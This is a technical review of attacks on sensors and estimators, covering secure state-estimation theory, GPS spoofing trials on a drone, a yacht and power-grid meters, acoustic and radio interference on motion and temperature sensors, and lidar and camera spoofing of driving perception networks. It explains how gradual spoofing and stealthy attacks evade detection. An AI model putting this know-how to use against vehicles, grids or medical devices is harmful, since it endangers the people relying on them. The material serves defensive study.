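Suppose a vehicle's state consists of its position along a road and its speed, and the controller knows its acceleration. The vehicle starts at 0 metres and travels at a steady 20 metres per second. It has two position sensors and one speed sensor, each giving a reading every second. The first position sensor reads 0, 20 and 40 metres, the second position sensor reads 30, 50 and 70 metres, and the speed sensor reads 20 metres per second throughout.

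The two position sensors disagree by 30 metres, and there are two possible explanations. The vehicle may have started at 0 with the second position sensor reading 30 metres too high, or it may have started at 30 with the first reading 30 metres too low. A difference in initial position alone changes the readings of both position sensors but never those of the speed sensor. With only two sensors affected, the system can detect one corrupted sensor but cannot correct for it.

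The two position sensors are equally believable only if the attacker adds a constant offset to one of them. Other attacks on the same vehicle are easier to correct. If the second position sensor drifted forward by an extra metre every second, its readings would imply a speed of 21 metres per second, while the first position sensor and the speed sensor would both imply 20. A sudden jump in the readings also reveals which sensor is corrupted, provided the estimator is still using readings from before the jump.

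*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem more generally. When *A* has an eigenvalue of 1, part of the state can stay constant, as a parked vehicle's position does, and a constant sensor error can be indistinguishable from a change in the state. Knowing that the error is constant is then not enough to find it, and estimating the state still requires assuming that only a few sensors are affected.

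A third, independent position sensor resolves the ambiguity. If it reads 0, 20 and 40 metres, a start at 30 metres would require two corrupted sensors instead of one. Any difference in state shows up in at least three sensors. Without noise, the speed sensor is unnecessary, because two successive readings from any position sensor also give the speed. The estimator can then calculate three complete states and take a majority vote.

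### Sensors that fail together

This count assumes that each event corrupts only one sensor. Suppose two of the three position sensors are GNSS receivers and the third matches lidar scans to a map. A spoofed satellite signal can shift the positions reported by both receivers by the same 30 metres. An estimator that treats the three sensors as independent then rejects the lidar, because the two receivers agree, and outputs the false position. This is a common-cause failure, and the two receivers should count as one sensor.

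The table shows what an estimator can guarantee if it counts sources correctly, at most one source is false, and the vehicle also has an independent wheel-speed sensor.

| Position sensors | Independent position sources | Can it always detect a false source? | Can it always correct one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GNSS receivers | 1 | No | No |
| One GNSS receiver, one lidar | 2 | Yes | No |
| Two GNSS receivers, one lidar | 2 | Yes | No |
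| One GNSS receiver, one lidar, one radar | 3 | Yes | Yes |

A second GNSS receiver helps if the first one breaks, but it adds no protection against a false satellite signal. If a vehicle also takes its speed from GNSS, spoofing can corrupt both its speed and its position.

Some shared causes are harder to spot. A lidar system may use GNSS to decide which part of the map to search, and unrelated sensors may share a power supply or clock. Fawzi and colleagues note that, in their model, a corrupted sensor can also mean a corrupted communication link. Three sensors that send their data over one link therefore count as one if an attacker controls that link.

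Shared causes of failure also limit redundancy when there is no attacker. If three sensors each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, two or more are wrong together about 3 times in 10,000. If a shared cause such as ice makes all three wrong 10 times in 10,000, it produces more than three times as many joint failures as chance does. Adding sensors of the same kind would make the chance failures rarer but would not reduce those caused by ice.

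### Whether better control can make up for missing sensors

Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a control rule brings the state to its target fast enough despite any attack on *q* sensors, then an estimator could also have recovered the state under those attacks. Controlling the plant without recovering its exact state therefore rarely lets a system tolerate more corrupted sensors, so engineers can design the estimator and the control rule separately without losing any resilience.

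The proof again uses two states that produce the same readings. Suppose one is the target. The controller must leave the plant at rest there, so its commands must have no effect. If the plant is in the other state, the controller receives the same readings and gives the same commands, so the plant moves as it would without control and can't reach the target any faster.

The "fast enough" condition matters because some plants settle without any control. A hot tank, for example, cools to room temperature whatever its thermometers read. The vehicle does not return to a chosen point on its own, so if it has only two position sensors and one may be false, no control rule can guarantee to bring it steadily to that point. In one of the two cases, it will end up 30 metres away.

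A controller needs less precise information to avoid a collision than to reach an exact point. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) considers systems with enough redundancy to detect *q* corrupted sensors but not always to correct them. The readings then leave a finite list of possible states, and the controller can choose a command that is safe for all of them. For example, if a vehicle approaching a stop line has two possible positions 30 metres apart, it can brake as though the one closer to the line were true. It may stop 30 metres short, but it won't cross the line. With less redundancy, the list can be infinite, and there may be no command that is safe for every state on it.

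Attackers may also change the commands sent to motors and valves. In *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) proved a matching condition for *s* corrupted sensors and *r* corrupted actuators. After any 2*s* sensors are removed, the remaining sensors must still determine the state, even if the commands to any 2*r* actuators are unknown. However, knowing the state doesn't restore control of a corrupted actuator, and Fawzi and colleagues note that a stabilising control rule does not generally exist when actuators are corrupted.

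### The cost of the search

The most reliable estimator searches for the smallest set of sensors whose corruption could explain the readings. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. With 35 sensors, there are 52,360 ways to choose 4 corrupted ones and more than 834 million ways to choose 12. Calculating how many corrupted sensors a design can tolerate may also require checking every subset, and 35 sensors have about 34 billion subsets.

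Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster estimator that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of corrupted sensors. Ordinary optimisation software can run it, but it is guaranteed to be correct only under a stricter condition. In simulations of the 14-bus grid, with the one indispensable sensor protected, it recovered the state in all 200 runs for each number of corrupted sensors up to 4, and in more than 90 per cent of runs for each number up to 12. The corrupted sensors were chosen at random, so an attacker who chose them carefully might cause more failures.

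Tan and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that uses the plant's structure, splitting it into simpler parts and taking a majority vote in each. It works if enough individual sensors can observe each part, as the three position sensors do in the vehicle. With less redundancy, the search again grows exponentially, so Tan and colleagues calculate a cautious limit on the commands without listing every possible state. This is faster but may restrict the machine more than necessary. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues use a logic solver to rule out many combinations at once, which shortened the search in their simulations.

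### What noise does to the guarantee

A small disagreement between real sensors may come from an attack or from ordinary noise. Mishra and colleagues therefore run a separate Kalman filter for each group of sensors that could be intact. They accept a group if, over a long period, its residuals are no larger than noise would explain. With three position sensors and at most one corrupted, any accepted pair contains at least one intact sensor, which limits how far a corrupted one can shift the estimate before the pair fails the test.

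Mishra and colleagues also proved a limit on accuracy. An attacker can make *q* sensors useless, for example by setting their readings to zero, so no estimator can guarantee better accuracy than the least accurate group of sensors that could remain. Their estimator comes arbitrarily close to this limit over a long enough period. The loss of accuracy can be large when one sensor is much better than the rest. If one position sensor is typically off by 1 metre and two others by 10 metres, the best combination of one reading from each is off by about 1 metre. Without the good sensor, the best combination is off by about 7 metres.

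This guarantee applies to an average over time. One reading that puts the vehicle 100 metres off adds only 1 square metre to the mean squared error over 10,000 readings, but may cause a crash. Lee and colleagues assume instead that noise never exceeds a fixed limit, which lets them bound the error that an undetected attack can cause at any moment. For three sensors that measure the same quantity to within 1 metre, with at most one corrupted, their formula gives a bound of about 2.7 metres.

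Noise also makes it harder to tell which sensor a slow attack has corrupted. Suppose the vehicle has two position sensors, and its speed sensor may read up to 0.2 metres per second too high or too low. If one position sensor drifts at that rate, the system can't use the speed sensor to determine which position is right, even after 150 seconds, when the two positions differ by 30 metres.

### When the sensor is a camera and the estimator is a network

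The proofs require equations that predict each reading from the state. Engineers have no such equations for a camera, because every pixel is a reading and its value depends on light, weather and everything else in view. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to nonlinear systems and tests them on a simulated wheeled vehicle. The method still needs a known model of how the vehicle moves and what its sensors measure. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues cite work that does not need an exact model, including a method that learns what normal data look like before an attack. That method can flag abnormal readings only if the data it learned from were clean.

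Designers can avoid predicting pixels by treating the network's output as one more sensor. For example, a network might estimate a car's position from an image, and the estimator could compare that position with GNSS and lidar. The theorem then applies if the network's error stays within known limits when nobody interferes, but training doesn't guarantee this for unfamiliar scenes. If fog misleads the network, the network could count as the one corrupted sensor the design tolerates, leaving no protection against a spoofed satellite signal. A VLA model that turns images directly into movements may not produce a position estimate to compare.

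A camera may have millions of pixels, but only those that differ between two possible scenes help distinguish them. If a road sign fills 400 pixels and the rest of the scene gives no clue to its meaning, at most 400 readings differ between two possible signs. By the same theorem, an attacker who can change any 200 of them can make the two signs indistinguishable, however large the image is. This is the limit for an ideal estimator, and a trained network may fail after much smaller changes.

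The assumption that the same sensors stay corrupted is reasonable when an attacker needs a long time to take over each one. Fawzi and colleagues defend it on those grounds, and *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still relies on it. But a misleading pattern beside the road can affect a car's front camera and then its side camera within seconds, without a takeover of either, so the assumption may hold only over a short window. Ballotta and colleagues consider the theory well established for estimators that work on a batch of past readings, but regard real-time estimation under changing attacks as an open problem.

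It is also hard to show that learned systems fail independently. Several cameras may see the same misleading pattern, and networks trained on similar images may misread it in the same way. If so, their agreement is no better evidence than agreement between two GNSS receivers that follow the same false signal.

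## Experiments on navigation, motion and process sensors

The proofs assume that an attacker can put an error of any size on a chosen sensor. An attacker who can't reach the wiring has to create the error from outside, with radio waves or sound, and physics limits which errors are possible. Researchers have tested those limits on sensors that output a number, such as a position, a rate of turn or a temperature. Almost all the machines in these tests used conventional estimators and controllers, and one had a human crew at the helm.

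### How a satellite receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code that identifies it, along with data on its orbit and clock. The receiver measures how late the code arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light. If *x* is the receiver's position, *s_i* the position of satellite *i* and *b* the error of the receiver's own clock, the measured distance is

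ρ_i = |x − s_i| + cb

where *c* is the speed of light. Position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of one microsecond in a single delay changes that distance by 300 metres.

An attacker who changes the signal delays by different amounts can change the receiver's calculated position. Adding the same delay to every signal changes only the calculated clock offset, *b*, so the receiver reports the correct position but the wrong time. A fixed receiver at a substation therefore can't detect a false time by checking that its position is correct.

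GPS signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are very weak when they arrive, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civil signals are also unencrypted, have a publicly documented structure and carry highly predictable data. Anyone with enough skill can generate a convincing copy. Military signals use secret codes and are much harder to imitate.

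A crude attack jams the receiver until it loses the satellite signals, then transmits false ones. The reported position or time usually jumps, and software can check for this. A gradual takeover avoids the jump. The attacker first transmits counterfeit signals that match the real ones at the receiver's antenna, so the reported position and time don't change. The attacker then makes the counterfeits slightly stronger, and the receiver starts to follow them because it tracks the strongest copy of each code. Once it does, the attacker slowly changes their delays. The receiver never loses its signals, and each new position is close to the last.

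### The Texas trials on a drone and a yacht

A controller that uses a false position moves the machine in the direction opposite to the error. If the reported position is the true position plus an error *e*, and the controller holds the reported position on target, the true position is the target minus *e*.

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a spoofing test on a small, unmodified helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in June 2012, carried out at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone hovered automatically at about 18 metres, and the transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 metres away. When the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, it descended to compensate. A safety pilot stood by to stop it drifting out of control.

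The drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height. However, its Kalman filter still used GPS vertical speed to predict the next height, and this was enough to bring the drone down. An independent sensor therefore protects less than it seems to if the estimator mixes its readings with data from the corrupted source.

Shepard and colleagues considered it easy to make a drone crash but difficult to steer it precisely. The false signals broke the drone's feedback loop, so the attacker had to do the autopilot's job, which required knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment.

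A year later, Bhatti and Humphreys tested spoofing on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, at the invitation of its crew. The false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways at half a metre per second. At an assumed speed of 15 knots, that is less than 4 degrees off course, which an ordinary ocean current could explain. The captain corrected for the apparent drift and so steered the yacht off its planned course. The bridge equipment gave no alarm, according to UT Austin, the researchers' university.

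A ship can check GPS against dead reckoning, which estimates its position from its last known position, heading and speed through the water. But the water moves too, and the crew normally measure the current by comparing dead reckoning with GPS. A slow false drift in the GPS position therefore looks like a current. A second GPS receiver would show the same drift.

Bhatti and Humphreys designed a detector for this case and tested it on the yacht's recorded data. It compared the two positions every 250 seconds. A shorter interval would leave too little drift to distinguish from the effect of currents, and a longer one would give the attacker more time between checks. At a false drift of half a metre per second, the yacht took less than seven minutes to leave a corridor that extended 200 metres either side of its route. The detector could check only once or twice in that time, and it missed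 the drift. When the researchers raised the false drift to 2 metres per second, the detector caught it before the yacht was 700 metres off its route in four of five runs. The runs differed only in when the checks began.

The width of safe water matters more than the detector's design. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that, if the crew accept one false alarm a month, the hardest attacks to detect would take a ship out of the 200-metre corridor unnoticed about 90 per cent of the time. With 3 kilometres of safe water on either side, the figure was 67 per cent, and with 7 kilometres or more it was close to zero. The method is therefore useful on the open sea but of little use in a harbour approach, where the crew can instead compare the radar picture with the coast.

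The yacht's speed sensor was broken during the trial, so the detector had to assume a constant speed. The transmitter was also on board, close to the yacht's antennas. The trial shows how a crew and a ship respond to a false position, but it provides little evidence of how easily someone on another vessel could create one.

### Newer trials

Transmitting false satellite signals in the open is illegal in most places, so researchers run tests at Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where the organisers have permission. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that when spoofing took effect at the 2024 event, one receiver's time and position jumped at the same moment. The jump made the attack easier to detect, since a receiver could have compared the satellite time with its own clock.

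*Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) used data from phones in a car at the same event. The organisers' jamming reached as far as 73 kilometres, but the spoofing that followed did not falsify every position. The spoofing was intermittent, mostly weaker than the jamming, and partly blocked by obstacles. Conditions favoured an attacker, since no one was trying to find or stop the transmitter.

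Other recent work has tried to evade specific checks. One check is whether two receivers a known distance apart report positions that far apart, since a single false signal reaching both may make them report the same place. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to shift receivers across an area together. At locations 1,000 metres from the attack's reference point, the reported distance between two receivers was wrong by only 0.97 metres on average. A spacing check would have to detect errors that small to raise an alarm, and ordinary position errors can be larger.

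Driverless cars combine satellite positions with data from lidar and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. They usually do this with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to sources with smaller expected errors. If the expected error is 0.1 metres for lidar and 1 metre for GPS, weighting each by one over the square of its error gives lidar 100 times the weight, so a false GPS shift of 2 metres moves the estimate by 2 centimetres. If the car enters a stretch with few landmarks and lidar's expected error rises to 1 metre, the same false shift moves the estimate by 1 metre.

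The error can then keep growing, because once the estimate has moved far enough, correct lidar readings no longer match it and the filter discards them as outliers. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) that this is more likely when the car accelerates or travels fast. By timing the attack to the car's motion, they raised the share of attempts that would take the car off the road from 59.5 per cent with an earlier method to 82 per cent. The share that would put it into oncoming traffic rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent. These attacks took on average about 17 and 22 seconds respectively.

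Zhang and colleagues evaluated these attacks on driving datasets and two existing localisation systems, and ran tests on real vehicles. They assumed that the attacker could follow the car's speed and heading continuously and keep the false signal's quality normal. The fusion software was conventional.

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) found a similar weakness in a drone. The drone's filter calculates a ratio for each GPS reading and rejects the reading if the ratio exceeds 1. During the test, the estimated position moved steadily away from the true one while the ratio stayed below 1. An attack that keeps the detector's score below its alarm threshold in this way is called stealthy. The check was again part of a conventional filter, which remained in use after AI was added to the navigation.

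*GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) tested a gradual takeover on equipment that lets cars exchange their positions. It cites a standard catalogue of attacks that classes this method as highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and materials it needs, but serious if it succeeds.

### False time in the power grid

Phasor measurement units, the synchronised grid meters mentioned earlier, use satellite time to measure voltage angles at distant points at the same instant. The voltage in a 60-hertz grid completes 60 cycles of 360 degrees every second, so a clock error of one millisecond produces an error of 21.6 degrees in the measured angle. In a 50-hertz grid, the error would be 18 degrees.

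The accuracy standard that applied to these meters allowed a total error of 1 per cent. Engineers draw each measurement as an arrow whose length is the voltage and whose direction is the angle. The error is the distance between the tips of the true and measured arrows, divided by the true arrow's length. If the arrows are equally long, a small angle error in radians equals this ratio, so the limit is 0.01 radians, or 0.573 degrees. At 21.6 degrees per millisecond, a timing error of 26.5 microseconds shifts the angle by that amount.

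In *Going Up Against Time*, Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler tested whether false satellite signals could cause an error that large. They placed two meters in the same room, giving one the correct time and the other the time from a receiver under attack. Any growing difference between the meters' readings came from the false time.

| Time since the start | Difference between the meters | What happened |
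|---|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | Too small to see on the operator's display | The receiver followed the false signals completely |
| About 11 minutes | 0.573 degrees | The meter broke the accuracy standard |
| About 14½ minutes | About 10 degrees | The difference was plain on the display |
| About 23 minutes | Still growing | The researchers withdrew the false signals |
| Over the next half hour | More than 70 degrees at its largest | The receiver ran on its own clock, still wrong, until it found the real signals |

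When the receiver lost the signals in the last stage, it lit an alarm on its front panel but kept sending the meter a time marked as valid, so the meter had no way to detect the error. This fault had little to do with the quality of the counterfeit signals. An ordinary loss of signal could cause the same problem more slowly, as the receiver's clock drifted.

False angles matter most where a machine acts on them. Shepard and colleagues describe an automatic control system in Mexico that compared the angles at the two ends of a transmission link. The difference stayed under 7 degrees with both main lines working or only one lost, but reached 14 degrees when both were lost. The operator therefore set the system to disconnect hydroelectric generators when the difference exceeded 10 degrees. A false time at one end could trigger a needless disconnection or, if the error ran the other way, hide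 the loss of both lines and leave the generators connected.

The experiment did not include a generator or a control scheme, so the disconnection is an inference from the measured angle. The inference is strong for that link because the rule was so simple, but it is a weak basis for predicting a wider blackout. A Department of Homeland Security assessment, reported in E&E News' *GPS vulnerabilities could open grid to hacks*, found that the electricity sector had enough redundancy to withstand most GPS disruptions, but that spoofing several targets could cause significant outages. It warned that the risk could grow as utilities came to rely on these meters. Inside GNSS's *Reliable GPS-Based Timing for Power Systems* likewise describes the danger as larger in a future where the meters play a significant part in running the grid.

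A grid estimator can catch some of these errors. A false clock shifts every angle from one meter by the same amount, so the power calculated from that meter's own voltage and current is still correct. But the angle between that meter and its neighbours is wrong, and is inconsistent with the power that conventional meters measure on the lines between them. The residual test from the earlier proofs can then raise an alarm if the grid has enough conventional meters nearby and the error is larger than their noise.

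### Sound and motion sensors

Drones and many robots balance using gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers. In small, cheap versions of both, a microscopic weight hangs on springs inside a chip. In an accelerometer, acceleration pushes the weight aside, and a circuit measures how far. In a gyroscope, the weight vibrates constantly, and rotation pushes it sideways.

Any weight on springs has a natural frequency, and small pushes at that frequency build up into a large movement, as they do on a playground swing. This effect is called resonance. Sound is a series of small pushes, so a tone at the right pitch can shake the weight inside a sensor as though the machine were moving. The right pitch differs between sensor models.

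Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, tested 15 models of gyroscope and found that sound disturbed seven. They then tested two drones in flight, with the sound source mounted on the drone itself, centimetres from the gyroscope. One lost control and crashed soon after the sound began in all 20 trials, while the other did neither. A gyroscope that reports rapid, false rotation makes the drone adjust its rotors to counter a movement that isn't happening.

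That attack produced only chaotic readings. In *WALNUT*, a study of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) could distort the readings of 75 per cent of the models and make 65 per cent report values they chose. In one demonstration, they steered a toy car by playing a sound file on the phone whose accelerometer controlled the car.

A fast vibration can become a steady false reading because the sensor takes readings only at intervals. Suppose it takes one reading a second and the vibration repeats exactly once a second. Every reading then catches the weight at the same point of its swing, so the vibration looks like a constant acceleration that averaging can't remove. A filter ahead of the sampling step should block such vibrations, but Trippel and colleagues found that in many sensor models the filter let them through or the amplifier before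 it distorted them.

The researchers tested two remedies that need only a software change. One takes readings at random moments, catching the sensor's moving mass at different points of its swing, so the false part of the signal averages out like ordinary noise. The other takes pairs of readings half a vibration apart, so the errors in each pair cancel. Both reduced the effect of many attacks, but neither can repair a reading that the amplifier has already distorted. Random sampling also needs many readings to average, which adds a delay that may be too long for a drone. Foam or a sealed case weakens the sound before it reaches the sensor, but adds weight and traps heat.

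### Interference in sensor wiring

Many temperature, pressure and flow sensors produce a very small voltage, which an amplifier enlarges before a converter turns it into a number. A thermocouple, a common temperature sensor, produces about 40 millionths of a volt per degree, so a false offset of 400 millionths of a volt shifts the reading by about 10 degrees.

The wire between sensor and amplifier also acts as an antenna. Radio interference makes the voltage in it swing quickly up and down by equal amounts, so the swings should average to zero. But an amplifier designed for slow signals can't follow fast ones accurately, and may amplify the upward swings slightly more than the downward ones. This shifts the average away from zero, an effect called rectification. A filter after the amplifier removes the swings but leaves the shift, which looks exactly like a real change in temperature.

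In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019) used this effect to change an infant incubator's temperature reading without touching the incubator. The controller heated or cooled in response to the false reading, and the temperature alarm did not sound. The researchers found that other kinds of sensor with similar amplifiers were also vulnerable, and that the usual protections in such devices were not enough. They built a prototype detector to flag the interference itself, since the temperature reading does not reveal it.

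Shielded cable reduces what the wire picks up, and a filter placed before the amplifier can remove fast signals before they turn into an offset. Either can fail at a gap in the shield or at frequencies the designer did not consider. A learned controller receives the number only after these steps, so it can't distinguish a rectified signal from real warmth. It could still detect that the temperature disagrees with other measurements if its training included such contradictions. In K-water's dosing software, for example, the other three measurements of the incoming water would not change. The incubator experiment did not involve a learned controller, so it doesn't show whether one would perform better.

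### What carries over to a guarded site

Distance weakens the sound attacks most. In open air, the intensity of sound falls with the square of the distance, so moving the source from 10 centimetres to 10 metres away makes the sound 10,000 times less intense at the sensor. A fence and a solid cabinet therefore protect a fixed machine well. They don't protect an inspection drone beyond the fence, or stop an attacker from playing the sound through a device they already control inside the site. Using two different sensor models also helps, because a tone that disturbs one may not affect the other.

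Electromagnetic interference also weakens with distance, and industrial plants usually have metal cabinets and better cable than consumer devices. The long cables between a tank and its control room are more exposed. A test on an incubator is therefore a poor guide to how far away the interference would work at a waterworks, though it demonstrates the mechanism reasonably well.

A fence gives much less protection against false satellite signals, because the antenna needs a clear view of the sky. The drone trial worked from 620 metres, farther than many substations are from the nearest public road. The grid-meter tests, however, used a cable or a shielded tent, where the researchers controlled both the real and the false signals. An attacker outside a real substation would have to match the real signals at an antenna whose exact position they might not know, and a mismatch could cause a jump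 visible in the receiver's clock. An attack that only disrupts the receiver doesn't need this precision, and it could still cause a site to act on the wrong time if the equipment there keeps labelling a lost signal as valid.

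## Experiments on cameras, lidar and the networks that interpret them

A controller can use a pressure gauge's reading directly, but a camera produces millions of brightness values that software must interpret before the machine can steer around anything. That software is usually a trained network, so the experiments on cameras and lidar mostly concern learned systems. In many vehicles, however, the network only finds objects, and conventional software plans the route and steers.

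### From pixels and laser returns to objects and movements

If a lidar's laser pulse returns after a time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the distance to the object is

d = ct / 2

so an echo after 200 billionths of a second means an object 30 metres away. The receiver records the returning light over time, keeps the strongest peaks and turns each one into a point. The points from all directions form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud.

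A detection network passes the pixels or points through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to combinations of those features, such as wheels. The network then gives each part of the scene a score for each kind of object, and the software reports an object wherever a score passes a threshold.

For example, a simplified car detector might start with a total of −3 and add 2 for each of these features it finds: a wheel, a windscreen and a car-shaped outline. It converts the total, *s*, into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s) and reports a car if the score is above 0.5.

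| Input | Total | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car in clear air | 3 | 0.95 | Car |
| A car in fog that hides two features | −1 | 0.27 | Nothing |
| Empty road with a pattern that triggers two features | 1 | 0.73 | Car |
| An overturned trailer, unlike anything in training | Unpredictable | Anything from 0 to 1 | Either |

Missing detail lowers the detector's confidence score, so it tends to miss objects. False detail can raise the score, causing the detector to report an object that isn't there or mislabel a real one, often with high confidence. Unfamiliar input has no typical effect, because the network wasn't trained on anything like it.

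False detail can mislead a network even when it is too faint for a person to notice. Suppose a network detects cars by computing a total from 10,000 pixels, and each pixel affects that total by 0.01 times its change in brightness, half of them upwards and half downwards. If random noise changes each pixel by about 0.05, the effects largely cancel and the total typically moves by 0.05. If an attacker makes changes of the same size but chooses the direction of each one, the total moves by 5, enough to make the network detect a car on an empty road.

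*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of vision-language-action (VLA) models, which output actions rather than a list of objects. One network turns the camera images into lists of numbers, another does the same for the instruction, and a language model combines them into codes for actions. A decoder then turns the codes into movements.

### Fog, rain, snow, dirt and glare

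According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), in bad weather camera images lose contrast and gain noise, lidar returns become sparse and unstable, and radar is less affected but gives only coarse shapes.

Fog droplets near a lidar sensor reflect some of the pulse back, which creates false returns, and weaken the light that reaches the real object. The object's echo may still arrive, but most lidars keep only the two or three strongest peaks in each direction and may discard it. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often this happens by recording the full returning signal. They filled part of a car park with machine-made fog and placed cars 10 to 20 metres away.

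In the lightest fog, where at least 70 per cent of the reflection's strength remained, the car's echo was among the three strongest peaks for 87.1 per cent of the laser rays aimed at it. That share fell to 65.8 per cent in moderate fog and 34.9 per cent in dense fog. A sensor that kept only the strongest peak would have detected the car with 11.6 per cent of the rays in dense fog.

A lidar may still detect a car after losing most of the points. A car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall at 15 metres covers nearly 8,000 of that sensor's rays, so even 11.6 per cent would leave about 900 points. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published detection results. Distance makes the problem worse because the light weakens exponentially as it travels through the fog to the car and back. If 40 per cent of the reflection from a car 20 metres away gets through uniform fog, only 16 per cent would get through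 from a car 40 metres away, before counting the usual loss with distance.

Yang and Bos (2026) found in *Beyond the Snowflakes* that lidar detection improved as snowfall became heavier in two collections of road data. Falling snow added noise, but vehicles in heavy snow also returned many more points. Yang and Bos suggest, but have not yet tested, that settled snow made the vehicles larger and turned shiny surfaces, which reflect a laser away, into matt ones that scatter some of it back. Judging a detector by its average score in "heavy snow" is therefore risky, because the weather may have changed the objects as well as the sensor's view of them.

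Dirt and glare remove information from a camera image before the network receives it. A splash of mud hides the same part of every frame, so waiting for more frames doesn't help as it does with rain streaks, which move. Glare drives pixels to their maximum value, and later processing can't recover the detail there. The laser-blinding tests on robot arms described below use an extreme form of glare.

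### Hidden and invented objects in lidar

A lidar can't distinguish its own laser's light from someone else's. Light reflected from a wall 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second, but if a counterfeit pulse arrives after 100, the lidar may report a point at 15 metres. Many such points can form an object, but to give it a believable shape, the attacker has to know where the lidar is aimed at each instant. This is easy to predict in older models because they repeat a fixed pattern. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) showed that an attacker could place shaped groups of false points in a strip of one such lidar's view, 8 degrees wide and more than 10 metres away. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates these attacks, cites later work that injected thousands of points per frame.

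Hiding an object takes less precision. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses, so the lidar records many false returns and loses the real echo among them. The points that should have outlined a pedestrian then scatter at random distances.

Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes the pattern hard to predict. Some also fingerprint their pulses by sending them in pairs with a particular gap and ignoring returns with a different gap. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop lidars from interfering with each other. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes lidars with these features as an effective defence against invented points. However, *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that existing attacks succeeded more than 35 per cent of the time against industry-grade detectors despite random timing. Part of the difference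 may come from how much each lidar varies its timing.

Fingerprints are weaker against flooding, because two pulses in a dense stream can have the right gap by chance. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, used this weakness to remove more than 96 per cent of the points in a region 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high on three commercial lidars. In roadside tests on a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, a simpler flooding attack hid objects at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. The attack designed to defeat fingerprints succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. If the hidden object stood beside the attacker and reappeared at that distance, the car would have about 1.2 seconds before it had to start braking.

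Nonaka's group at Keio University has built a lidar chip intended to make fingerprints harder to match. In *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) vary both the gap between two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. Distance and a dark surface weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey. The receiver accepts a pair only if

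|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt and *r* are the gap and ratio it sent, the marks ^ show what it measured, and τ and ε are small tolerances. If a random false pair has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the gap and an independent 1 in 10 chance of matching the ratio, it has only a 1 in 100 chance of matching both.

During a flooding attack that would otherwise have wiped out the whole point cloud, the method preserved 73 per cent of it, and a pedestrian 40 metres away stayed visible. The test took place indoors. Nonaka and colleagues applied the strength check afterwards to two recorded scans, rather than on the chip in real time, and did not test attacks that relay the lidar's own pulses.

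False lidar returns can also corrupt a machine's estimate of its own position, which often comes from matching the point cloud to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world demonstration of such an attack on a robot travelling a long distance. Lidar is a useful check on GNSS, but an attacker who can reach both can corrupt both. *D-SLAMSpoof* proposes a defence that suppresses sudden position errors, though the best settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

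### From one bad frame to a wrong action

Vehicles rarely act on one frame. A tracking program connects detections over time and may keep an object in its list for a few frames after the detector loses it. Suppose it drops an object after five misses in a row. If an attack hides a pedestrian in half the frames, and the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the pedestrian in any given five consecutive frames is about 3 per cent. If the attack works in 96 per cent of frames, the chance is 82 per cent. Real frames aren't independent, since an attack that works from one angle will probably work from almost the same angle a tenth of a second later.

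*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces these steps through 121 papers on sensor attacks. For example, a fake car has to appear very close to cause hard braking directly, and placing one within 5 metres is difficult on modern lidars. A fake car farther away may still cause braking if it seems to move steadily towards the vehicle's path, because the tracker registers it as a real car, the prediction software predicts a collision, and the planner brakes. The assessment is based on expert judgement instead of measured crash rates, and it leaves out vehicles in which a single network converts sensor data directly into steering commands.

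Commercial traffic-sign readers often store a sign's location in memory, so a brief misreading may not change what the car does. Research summarised by the news aggregator daily.dev found that some published attacks fooled particular commercial systems every time but did not work on such systems generally, partly because of this memory. Memory can also preserve a mistake if the car misreads the sign at first.

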